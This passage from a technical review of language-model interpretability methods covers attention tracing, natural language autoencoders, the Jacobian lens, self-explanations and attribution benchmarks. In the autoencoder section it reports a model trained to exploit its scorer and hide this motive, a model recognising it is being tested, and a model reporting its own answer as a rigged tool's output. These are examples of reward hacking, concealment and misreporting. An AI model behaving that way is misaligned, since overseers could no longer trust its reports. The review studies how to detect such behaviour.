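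where $p_k$ is a direction on the query side, $q_k$ its partner on the key side and $\sigma_k$ the strength of the pair. A pair raises the score only if both positions contain their part of it, which *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) compares to a key and a lock. The method assumes that these directions correspond to meaningful features, a claim that *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) defends.

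Franco and Crovella deal with the softmax by replacing the attention weight with relative attention, which is the score of the chosen position minus the average score of the others. They then need only one run of the model to find a small set of directions, and a small set of earlier components writing along them, that account for this difference. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, reports that the sets of directions were consistently small. It also describes signals that create attention sinks, which are positions that attract attention regardless of their content.

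Relative attention is linear, so it is easy to split among components, but it can give credit to components that hardly affect the attention weights. Suppose "Sally" scores 4, "sad" scores 1 and a third word scores −5. The relative attention of "Sally" is $4 - (1-5)/2 = 6$. If a component lowers the third word's score to −11, the relative attention of "Sally" rises to 9. Yet the attention weight on "Sally" stays at about 0.95, because the third word was already getting almost none.

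Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, correct this with a method called ACC++. Each candidate signal is what one earlier component writes along one direction. ACC++ scores the candidates with Integrated Gradients, using the actual attention weight as the target, and removes the highest-scoring ones until the weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats this for the heads that wrote those signals, working back towards the input.

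On the Mary-and-John sentences, the resulting graphs are much smaller than those of the original method, ACC. The researchers also had a language model describe each signal and a judge check the description against text where the signal was strong and against random text:

| Model | Edges with ACC | Edges with ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
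| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

A signal counts as interpretable if its description fits the strong examples significantly more often than the random ones. This is a fairly weak criterion, yet fewer than a third of the signals in the largest of the three models meet it. The smaller graphs are guaranteed to explain where heads attended, but not the model's answer, because the removal test measures only attention weights. In separate tests, however, removing some of the signals often affected task performance, though it barely changed the residual stream.

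The traces depend on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads in GPT-2 small mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Another head writes the same feature at "to", and a Name Mover head then attends to "Kelly" because the features at the two tokens match. If the correct name comes first, it isn't the second item, so the same Name Mover relies on more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the traces varied more with wording, such as whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then". Two similar documents could therefore lead to the same kind of error through different signals, even in the same head.

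Franco and colleagues also traced how Gemma-2 2B answers the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. At the prompt's last word, "is", the MLP in layer 17 adds a feature that makes a head in the next layer attend to "Dallas" for its geographic associations. That head then moves "Austin" to the last position. But ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so it can't show which words led layer 17 to add the feature.

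### Testing for a suspected match

A researcher who already suspects what a head is matching can look for it directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect many queries $q$, each with a key $k^+$ that matches it in the property of interest and a key $k^-$ that does not. Everything else should stay the same on average. They then compute

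$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\bigl[q\,(k^{+})^{\top}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[q\,(k^{-})^{\top}\bigr]$$

As a small example, let the first entry of each vector be a category $z$, which is 1 or −1 equally often, and the second a constant. With $q = k^+ = (z, 1)$ and $k^- = (-z, 1)$, the result is

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}-1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

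The constant cancels, leaving only the category's direction. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ finds such directions in larger vectors. Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small attention heads trained on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. It recovered the correct number of dimensions for each property when the head had enough dimensions for all the properties, but not when the properties had to share dimensions.

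One study of Llama 3.1-8B used prompts that put nine objects in labelled boxes and ended with a question such as which box the jam is in. An attention head can find the box by the object's place in the list or by its name. In most of the heads examined, place took up two or three dimensions and name took up nine or ten. Exchanging either part between the keys of two boxes moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging random directions had a negligible effect.

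Because the attention score is linear in the query, the researchers could also split it into a part for place, a part for name and an unexplained remainder. In one example, the head relied more on the name. The place part also favoured box B and the name part favoured box A, though both boxes were wrong. The softmax can hide these errors in the final attention weights.

The method finds only properties that someone has thought to test. For the witness summary, an operator might suspect that a head matched "the second car" with the second traffic light in the statement instead of the light that car drove through. To check this, the operator would need a large set of statements in which the two lights differ; Lee and colleagues used 3,000 prompts for the boxes.

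## Explanations in words: reading activations and asking the model

An operator with no suspected match to test would first want to know how the model interpreted the witness statement at each point in the text. If the model's activations represent a car running a red light at the point where the statement describes the second car driving through on green, the model misread the statement before it wrote anything. If that idea first appears in the middle of the summary, the error more likely arose during the writing.

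The question here is what the model inferred and at which token, rather than which token mattered. The two questions are related because an activation can depend only on its own token and earlier ones. An inference present at the sixth word therefore can't come from the thirteenth, but it may come from any of the first six words or from what the model learned in training.

### Turning an activation into text and back

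A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a short text about one activation, in this case the residual stream vector at one position after one layer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May. An NLA consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

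1. The activation verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The activation itself takes the place of one token's embedding in this prompt. The verbalizer then writes an explanation of a few short paragraphs.
2. The activation reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the explanation, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its vector at the last token into a guess at the original activation.

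Nobody knows what an activation really represents, so there are no correct explanations to learn from. Training instead minimises the average error of the round trip:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is the verbalizer's text and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. No gradient can pass through the sampled words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller error.

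An untrained copy writes nonsense when an activation is inserted among its embeddings. So the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of various text snippets, and first trained both models on these summaries. Reinforcement learning then includes a penalty for moving the verbalizer too far from this starting point.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the error to the error from always guessing the average activation. Errors of 0.15 and 0.5, for example, give a fraction of 0.7. The initial summaries gave 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

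Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports two other results, both on safety testing. In the first experiment, an AI agent investigated a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. Without access to the model's training data, the agent found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with other tools. When the agent could search the pretraining data, where the researchers had planted the relevant documents, it did well with search alone and the NLA added nothing. In the second experiment, on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, explanations indicated that Opus 4.6 recognised a test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

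Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test an explanation. They edit the text, reconstruct activations from the original and edited versions, and add the difference to the model's real activation. In one test, the NLA's explanation of an activation in Opus 4.6, taken just before the model wrote the second line of a rhyme about a carrot, mentioned a rabbit. When "rabbit" was changed to "mouse" and related words were changed to match, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" in only about half of the attempts. This shows that the explanation had some connection to what the model wrote next.

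NLAs take a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B's NLA took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### The Russian reply

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one example from the system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model, it replied in Russian to an English message that begins "Mom is sleeping in the next room and I'm sitting here drinking vodka". The user adds that it is 3 AM, that they can't sleep and feel like dying, and wonders who would take care of their mother.

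The verbalizer's explanations mentioned Russian before the model had processed the obvious cue, "vodka", which is the thirteenth word. At "next", the sixth word, the explanation included "the text opens with Russian". At "sitting", the tenth, it described "a user message in broken English, likely translated from Russian". A sparse autoencoder feature that makes "Russia" and "Moscow" more likely also became active at "next".

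Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. "Vodka" was therefore not necessary for the Russian reply. It may still have made Russian more likely, since the model can answer in Russian even after a change that lowers the probability of doing so.

The researchers examined four more conversations, in which the model had switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the explanations mentioned the right language long before the model wrote in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. So the verbalizer was not naming languages at random.

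The idea of a Russian speaker was so persistent, and appeared so long before any plausible cue, that the researchers suspected faulty training data. If someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, the model would have learned to guess a user's native language from English text and answer in it. The researchers later found training examples of exactly this kind. This is strong evidence, though retraining the model without those examples would test the explanation more directly.

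Suppose the operator had scored each token in the message by its effect on the logit of the reply's first Russian token minus that of a likely English one. If several phrases were each enough to suggest Russian, leave-one-out would give all of them scores near zero, as it did for the two mentions of the red light. If "vodka" strengthened a guess that the model had already made, another method might rank it first, and the operator might wrongly conclude that the model associates the drink with Russia. Replacing the word would correct that mistake. But scores for the user's words could not reveal the faulty training examples that caused such weak cues to have so much effect.

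The explanations narrow the cue for the early guess to the first six words and whatever came before the message, but they don't identify it. To find it, the operator would have to reword the opening and check whether the Russia feature still becomes active at "next".

### Reconstruction without truth

Explanations can contain false details. The explanation at "next" described the text as opening with Russian, but the whole message was in English. For the carrot rhyme, the NLA's explanation included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat during training, although reconstruction kept improving. An operator can check claims about the input against the text, but not claims about the model's reasoning.

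*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the training measure "compares vectors rather than claims". If a verbalizer writes "Korean" for every Russian text and "Russian" for every Korean one, a reconstructor trained alongside it can learn the swap and recover the original activations perfectly from false explanations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found something similar in an artificial setting where it could determine exactly which claims were true. The verbalizer and reconstructor consistently developed private codes, in which reconstruction depended on false wording.

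Critics have found the same weakness in language models. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Chalnev on a closely related method. That method's explanations were specific enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at determining what the same activations contained. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* changed the summaries used at the start of training an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When these summaries contained entirely implausible statements, the finished NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

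Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. A code in the exact wording is therefore unlikely, but a code that consistently swapped "Russian" and "Korean" would survive translation. They also found that deleting a single true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the results for individual texts were noisy. Together with the experiment on implausible summaries, these results suggest that the truth of the explanations comes largely from the summaries the NLA starts with, and only partly from training on reconstruction.

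They advise trusting themes more than details, giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, and confirming findings with another method. The Russian case meets these conditions. The sparse autoencoder feature is especially useful there because a verbalizer is a full language model, which might recover the user's words from the activation and then itself infer that the writer is Russian. A feature is a simple linear reading of the activation, so it has far less capacity to add such an inference.

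*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about an activation. An oracle that can recover the input text may answer from that text, which makes it hard to test whether it read anything else from the activation. The paper also reports vague answers and hallucinations.

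In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B on tasks with known answers. In one task, the model had to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of a few activations than when it read the text. The activations evidently contained information that the model did not use when asked directly.

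Bazzani and Mossing also improved the NLA by giving it activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions, and by rewarding accurate claims briefly at the end of training. False claims became substantially less common. When they rewarded accuracy throughout training, the explanations became vague. Explanations of maths problems and historical texts became less informative after the first part of training, even as reconstruction improved.

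The results are weaker still for silent reasoning. Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can Activation Verbalizers Surface an Internal Chain of Thought?*, tested whether NLAs for open models can reveal how a model solves a maths problem when it writes no steps. Their answer was "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

### The Jacobian lens

A cheaper way to read an activation is to compute which words it tends to make the model write. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published the Jacobian lens in July. For each layer $\ell$, they average the derivatives of the final vectors with respect to the vectors in that layer:

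$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{L}}{\partial x_t^{\ell}}\right]$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$ in them, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, so it includes effects on words the model might write much later. Leaving out rescaling, the score of a word $y$ for an activation is then

$$w_y^{\top} J_\ell\, x_t^{\ell}$$

and the output of the lens is the list of words with the highest scores. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula gives the logit lens, an older method that treats a middle layer as if it were the last one.

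Averaging over prompts separates what an activation represents from how one prompt uses it. For example, in a question about capitals, nudging an activation along a hypothetical "Texas" direction might raise the logit of "Austin" by 2 and that of "Texas" by 1. The same nudge might raise "Houston" by 2 in a second prompt and "Dallas" by 2 in a third, while raising "Texas" by 1 in both. The average increase across the three prompts is 1 for "Texas" and 0.67 for each city, so the lens ranks "Texas" first.

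The lens produces words by applying derivatives averaged over other prompts to a single activation, whereas the Jacobian Scopes of Liu and colleagues score a prompt's tokens using derivatives from that prompt.

These words don't have to appear in the input or the output. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed an instruction to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens returned "halfway" and "done" at intermediate layers. But the lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

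Improvements have mainly tried to reduce that noise. The R-lens computes the derivatives with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. The J++ lens, which Anthropic presented in October, adds another correction by sorting each layer's activations into clusters and computing a separate $J_\ell$ for each. It then combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the noisy ones. It also filters out spurious words. In the developers' tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version.

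How well the lens works on small models is less clear. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the original version did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. An operator with a small model therefore has reason to compare both lenses before relying on either.

### From a readable state to its source

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and puts the Jacobian lens in the first group. The lens can show that "Russian" is present at some token, but not how the model arrived at it.

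One of the experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how far apart the place and the source can be. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula, enclosed in tags, that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. According to the NLA, the information about the reward was strongly present at the ">" that closes the final tag. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations for that token and steered the model with the difference, which made odd numbers more common. But a closing bracket contains no rule about even numbers. Attention heads must have brought the information there from the formula. (The behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.)

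In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a calculation whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 as if that were the tool's result. NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this by linking the reported 491 to the user's question. Features for a number ending in 91 were already active there, and they outweighed features for a number ending in 92 at the tool's output.

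An operator could also score input tokens by their effect on a readout. The lens score for "Russian" at "next" depends on the words before "next", so the methods for explaining a logit can also explain this score. The operator could delete or reword those words one at a time and recompute the score to see which of them raised it. This would explain the model's early guess, but the operator would still have to check that the guess affected the reply.

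Without such a step, explanations of activations have done poorly at identifying causes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had a model predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. None of the three tools they tested for reading activations, including NLAs, improved on predictions made from the conversation alone, even after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night optimising how the predictor used each tool. When an edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's text explicitly named the edited feature as the cause in only 0.6% of cases. Usually the text mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, and the predictor had to guess whether one had led to the other.

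Bazzani and Mossing came to a similar result with a test close to what operators ask. They gave 31 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen answered the last question wrong, they asked it again without the square. The square had caused the error if Qwen now answered correctly, but not if it gave the same wrong answer. For 438 cases of each kind, another model read the NLA's explanation of the activation at the square and estimated whether the square had caused the error. These estimates became more accurate over the first 100 steps of the NLA's training, but neither longer training nor any of the improvements to the NLA raised their accuracy further.

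The researchers think activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. This is plausible, because a model can write its answer without computing what it would have written otherwise. To find that out, the operator has to change the prompt and run the model again.

### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask the model why it answered as it did. This requires no access to the weights, and the reply is easy to read. But the model writes its explanation in a new computation, with the whole conversation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it may then draw conclusions it had not drawn when it answered, and that it may not report them honestly. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that models often give convincing reasons for decisions that rest on hidden biases or shortcuts.

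Unlike an explanation written afterward, reasoning that the model writes before its answer can affect that answer. It can still leave out the input that mattered, as with the misleading hints that Macar and colleagues studied.

Researchers test a model's explanations of its own answers by changing the input. In the study on faithfulness training, they add a factor such as a biasing hint, then check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the hint. After training, models could identify which factors had influenced them, but still struggled to name those factors when asked to explain a decision. An operator may therefore learn more by asking whether a particular sentence influenced the answer than by asking for reasons in general.

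*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures whether explanations are useful for prediction. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, and predicts how the first model will answer altered versions of the question. The simulatability gain is

$$\text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the gain is 8 percentage points. The paper concludes that self-explanations help. An explanation can help without being complete, since naming one of three influential sentences improves some predictions.

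*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models to propose an edit to the input that would change their answer, which is easier to check. It applies the edit and records whether the answer changes, how small the edit is, and whether it affects the words that people consider relevant. The study covers ten open models on two tasks, judging the sentiment of a text and judging whether one sentence follows from another. An operator can test each proposed edit by running the model once more. For example, if asked what would have to change for the summary to mention a green light, the model may propose rewording a sentence of the witness statement. If the new summary mentions a green light, that edit is enough to change the output, though other edits might be too.

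Research on introspection examines whether models have any access to their own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Lindsey added vectors for known concepts to a model's activations and asked the model about its internal state. The models could sometimes report the added concept, which the Transformer Circuits Thread describes as evidence that language models can introspect. However, reporting a concept is easier than naming the input it came from.

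The work on the Jacobian lens suggests a limit on what such reports can cover. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model can put only a small part of its representations into words. When they suppress that part, the model can still write fluently and understand its input, but it has trouble with more complex reasoning. Much of the processing therefore takes place where the model can't report on it, and even an honest self-explanation may omit a word that affects the output through this processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention an extreme case, a model with a planted trigger that mechanistic methods can detect but the model may be unable to describe.

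## Tests in which the right answer is known

When researchers plant a trigger, they know which words set it off, so they can check an explanation against the truth. They can't do this for most outputs, because a faithful explanation has to match what the model computed, which nobody knows. Judging an explanation by how convincing it looks is a poor substitute. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision. If a score highlights the red light in the witness statement, most operators will find that plausible whether or not the model used it.

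Researchers can change the input according to the scores and check whether the output changes as the scores predict. They can also build a task where they already know what the model has to use.

### Removing and keeping the top words

A deletion test removes tokens one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and tracks the probability of the original output. An insertion test starts from a blank input and restores tokens in the same order. If the scores are good, the probability falls quickly in the deletion test and rises quickly in the insertion test.

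Comprehensiveness and sufficiency do the same for a fixed set $R$ of top-scoring tokens:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ without } R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid R \text{ alone})$$

Suppose the probability of "red" is 0.8 with the whole statement, 0.3 without the top three words and 0.7 with only those three. Comprehensiveness is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and sufficiency is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means the selected words preserve most of the probability.

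A wrong explanation can score the same as a right one on these tests. For example, the model with a backup copies "red" from the early mention and would use the late mention only if the early one were missing. If one method correctly identifies the early mention and another identifies the late one, both methods score 0 on both measures, because deleting either mention leaves the output unchanged, and so does keeping only that mention.

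A text without its most important words is also unlike nearly anything in the model's training data. If removing them lowers the output's probability, the words may have mattered, or the model may handle broken text badly. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes that many implementations substitute a baseline token to keep the length or the tokenisation stable, but a sentence full of padding tokens is unusual for the model too. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses soft versions of the tests, which alter each token partially, by an amount that depends on its score.

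*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance (agreement), and the altered inputs must be of a kind the model met in training (validity). Gradients fail on agreement because they measure the effect of tiny changes, not of removing a word. Deletion fails on validity because it produces inputs unlike those in training. The solution is to train the model on texts with masked tokens, which doesn't help an operator whose model already exists.

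### A password in a long text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, a paper from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, hid one useful sentence in a long irrelevant text. The sentence gives the password to "the zone of Hagazin" as "Yin", and a question at the end asks for the password. Because the place is invented, the model can't know the answer from training. The researchers first checked that the model answered correctly, then scored every input token for its influence on "Yin". Their measure is

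$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{scores of system prompt, secret sentence and question}}{\text{scores of all tokens}}$$

They tested seven existing methods and one of their own, ABO. Some of the hit ratios, in percent:

| Method | Llama-2-7B, 1,000 tokens | Llama-2-7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 1,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.5 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
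| Gradient norm | 11.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| Gradient times input | 12.2 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| TokenSHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 17.7 | 5.2 | 15.5 | 3.7 |
| AT2 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 20.4 | 5.6 |
| ABO | 41.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 15.4 |

Gradient norm is the length of the gradient at each token, and AT2 is the method from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. At 10,000 tokens, every older method gave more than 90% of the credit to irrelevant text. Much of that credit went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

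The percentages make the results look worse than they are. Giving every token an equal score yields 7.5% at 1,000 tokens, so about 75 tokens count as relevant. With AT2 on Llama, the average relevant token scored 3.3 times as high as the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens, and 3.7 times as high at 4,000. The relevant tokens stood out at least as clearly at 4,000 tokens, but there were over four times as many irrelevant ones, and their small scores added up to a larger share of the total. Gradient times input did fail at 4,000 tokens, where it was slightly worse than equal scores.

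A second experiment fits this reading. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and checked whether Qwen3-14B still answered correctly. With half the tokens removed, accuracy was 79.6% for gradient norm and 81.2% for AT2, compared with 45.5% for the equal-score baseline. With 95% removed, accuracy was 10.1% for gradient norm, 36.2% for AT2 and 51.2% for ABO. So the older scores, gradient norm and AT2, are good enough to discard the useless half of a document, but much less reliable for finding the few words the answer depends on.

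ABO stands for attention bias optimization. It gives each input token $i$ a number $\alpha_i$, which it adds to the attention score of that token in every head and layer before the softmax. It then adjusts these numbers to minimise

$$-\log p_{\alpha}(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

where $p_\alpha$ is the model's probability with the added biases and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The first term favours tokens that make the output more likely when the model attends to them more, and the second keeps the number of such tokens small. The idea came from prompts with three conflicting passwords, where the model tended to choose the first. Adding bias to the second raised the probability of its password from about 14% to about 40%.

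ABO finds tokens that would raise the probability if the model attended to them more, but the model may not have relied on them in the original run. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results vary between runs and that optimising each example takes a lot of computation. Even ABO gave about 85% of the credit to irrelevant text at 10,000 tokens. I wouldn't assume that a perfect method would have a hit ratio of exactly 100%, since irrelevant text can still make a model more or less confident in the right answer.

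### One example that settles the rule

Retrieving a password requires no reasoning. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, tested a case where the model has to work out a rule from examples in the prompt. Most of the examples fit two rules. If "a a" becomes "a a a a", the rule may be to add two letters or to double the number. A single example, in which "t t t" becomes "t t t t t", settles it in favour of adding two. When the model then correctly turns "x" into "x x x", a good method should give that example one of the two highest scores. (The model needs one of the ambiguous examples as well, to compare it with.)

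There were five tasks of this kind and a simpler value-lookup task, each with 360 questions. The six models came from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families and had 2 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the tasks and kept only the correct answers.

Erasing one example at a time generally worked best. Among the gradient methods, plain gradient norm usually did best and Integrated Gradients did worst. The comparison was slightly uneven because the other methods were used to explain why the model chose the right answer over the one from the rival rule, while Integrated Gradients was used to explain only the right answer. No method did well on three of the tasks, which involved rules about words and grammar.

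Erasure has a built-in advantage here, since nobody can infer the rule without the deciding example. Yet on some tasks it found that example only about half the time. To see why, Ye and colleagues removed the deciding example and checked which rule Gemma-2-2B fell back on:

| Task | Correct without the example, rule A | Correct without the example, rule B | Erasure ranks the example first |
|---|---|---|---|
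| Add or multiply | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% |
| Verb or object | 100% | 0% | 50.3% |
| Tense or article | 98% | 2% | 50.0% |

In the verb-or-object task, the model always assumed rule A when the prompt didn't settle which rule applied. In the half of the questions where rule A was correct, the deciding example therefore made no difference to the answer. Ye and colleagues count these cases as failures of erasure, but erasure correctly indicated that the model didn't need the example to give its answer. The researchers knew which example a reader with no preference between the rules would need, but the model preferred rule A. A task with a built-in answer therefore doesn't always show what the model used.

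As models got larger, gradient methods tended to do worse, and asking the model to name the most helpful example tended to work better. With 50 or 100 examples in the prompt, however, Gemma-2-2B got much worse at naming the right one, while the gradient methods held up or improved. Ye and colleagues looked at which example ranked highest, and that ranking isn't affected when many irrelevant tokens each get a little credit, so their result is compatible with the password test despite the apparent contradiction.

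All the methods did worse when a model wrote out its reasoning before answering. On the adding task with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, erasure placed the deciding example in the top two in only 17.4% of cases, and it assigned 82.1% of the credit to the model's own reasoning. To trace such an answer to the prompt, an operator first has to decide how to handle that reasoning.

### The document or the model's memory

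Operators who supply documents to a model often want to know whether an answer came from the documents or from training. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues published a test of this in October 2025 in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, which Sun's thesis reprints. It is one of the few direct comparisons of classical and mechanistic methods that use the same tokens and have a known right answer.

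The researchers gave models documents that contradict what the models had learned. One document says that Newport County A.F.C., a Welsh football club, has its headquarters in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the document, while the researchers count the answer "Newport" as coming from memory. Other prompts contain either an irrelevant document or two documents with different answers, shown in both orders. The study covers four datasets and five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

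The mechanistic method, MechLight, uses direct logit attribution to score how much each attention head favours "Ankara" over "Newport". It picks the head in any layer that most favours the model's answer and uses that head's attention weights as token scores. The classical methods were token deletion, Integrated Gradients and the attention weights of one head in the last layer.

Sun and colleagues measured how much the five highest scores reduce uncertainty about whether the answer came from the document or from memory. If the two sources are equally common, removing 20% of that uncertainty is roughly like guessing the source correctly 76% of the time instead of 50%. They also recorded 1 divided by the answer word's rank, which is 0.5 for second place and 0.1 for tenth.

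| Method | Uncertainty removed, document or memory | Uncertainty removed, which of two documents | Rank score, one document | Rank score, two documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 | 0.526 |
| Token deletion | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.175 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | about 9% | – | 0.310 | 0.436 |
| Attention, last layer | about 9% | – | 0.147 | 0.162 |

(These figures are for documents that contradict the model's memory. The rank scores for one document are medians, except for attention, where the figure is a mean.)

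MechLight did best overall, though deletion was slightly better at telling whether an answer came from the document or the model's memory when the two conflicted. Deletion's results varied widely between models and datasets. All the methods got worse as documents got longer. With two long documents, deletion and Integrated Gradients tended to favour the later one, while both attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. These preferences remained when the researchers swapped the documents. In HETA's own 2,000-item test set, the relevant passage is always in the second part, so a method biased towards later text could score well because of that bias.

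The comparison favored MechLight, so its better results may not mean that looking inside the model works better. MechLight is given both candidate answers and explains the choice between them, whereas deletion and Integrated Gradients explain only the logit of the answer the model gave. Contrastive versions of those methods might have done better. Integrated Gradients also used only 10 steps, half the minimum that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest, and took padding tokens as its baseline. Ye and colleagues found padding to be a worse baseline than zero vectors on all six of their tasks with Gemma-2-2B.

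The comparison with last-layer attention is cleaner, because both methods take their scores from the attention weights of a single head. Choosing that head from any layer, by its effect on the competing answers, raised the rank score for two documents from 0.162 to 0.526. Knowing which head to look at evidently helped a great deal, even though attention weights alone are an unreliable guide.

The label "memory" is less certain than the label "document". In the Newport example, the model may have copied "Newport" from the club's name in the question, or from the document's description of the club as "based in Newport, Wales", instead of recalling it. The study also covers only short answers, each from a single source, so it provides little evidence about summaries that combine several sentences.

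Sun and colleagues were surprised that Integrated Gradients and attention did so badly, because both had scored high on comprehensiveness-style deletion tests. But elsewhere in the paper, they read the same kind of results as a sign that scores on these tests correlate with practical usefulness. It remains unclear whether a good deletion score predicts a good score on tasks with a known answer.

Most other comparisons between the two families rely on deletion. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares gradients and attention with information flow routes and DePass on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by masking the tokens each method ranks highest. Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK against AttnLRP in a similar way. The grammatical tests of Ferrando and colleagues do have an expected answer, but it comes from the rules of grammar, not from the model. I know of no test that compares full attribution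 graphs with classical scores on tokens whose role is known.

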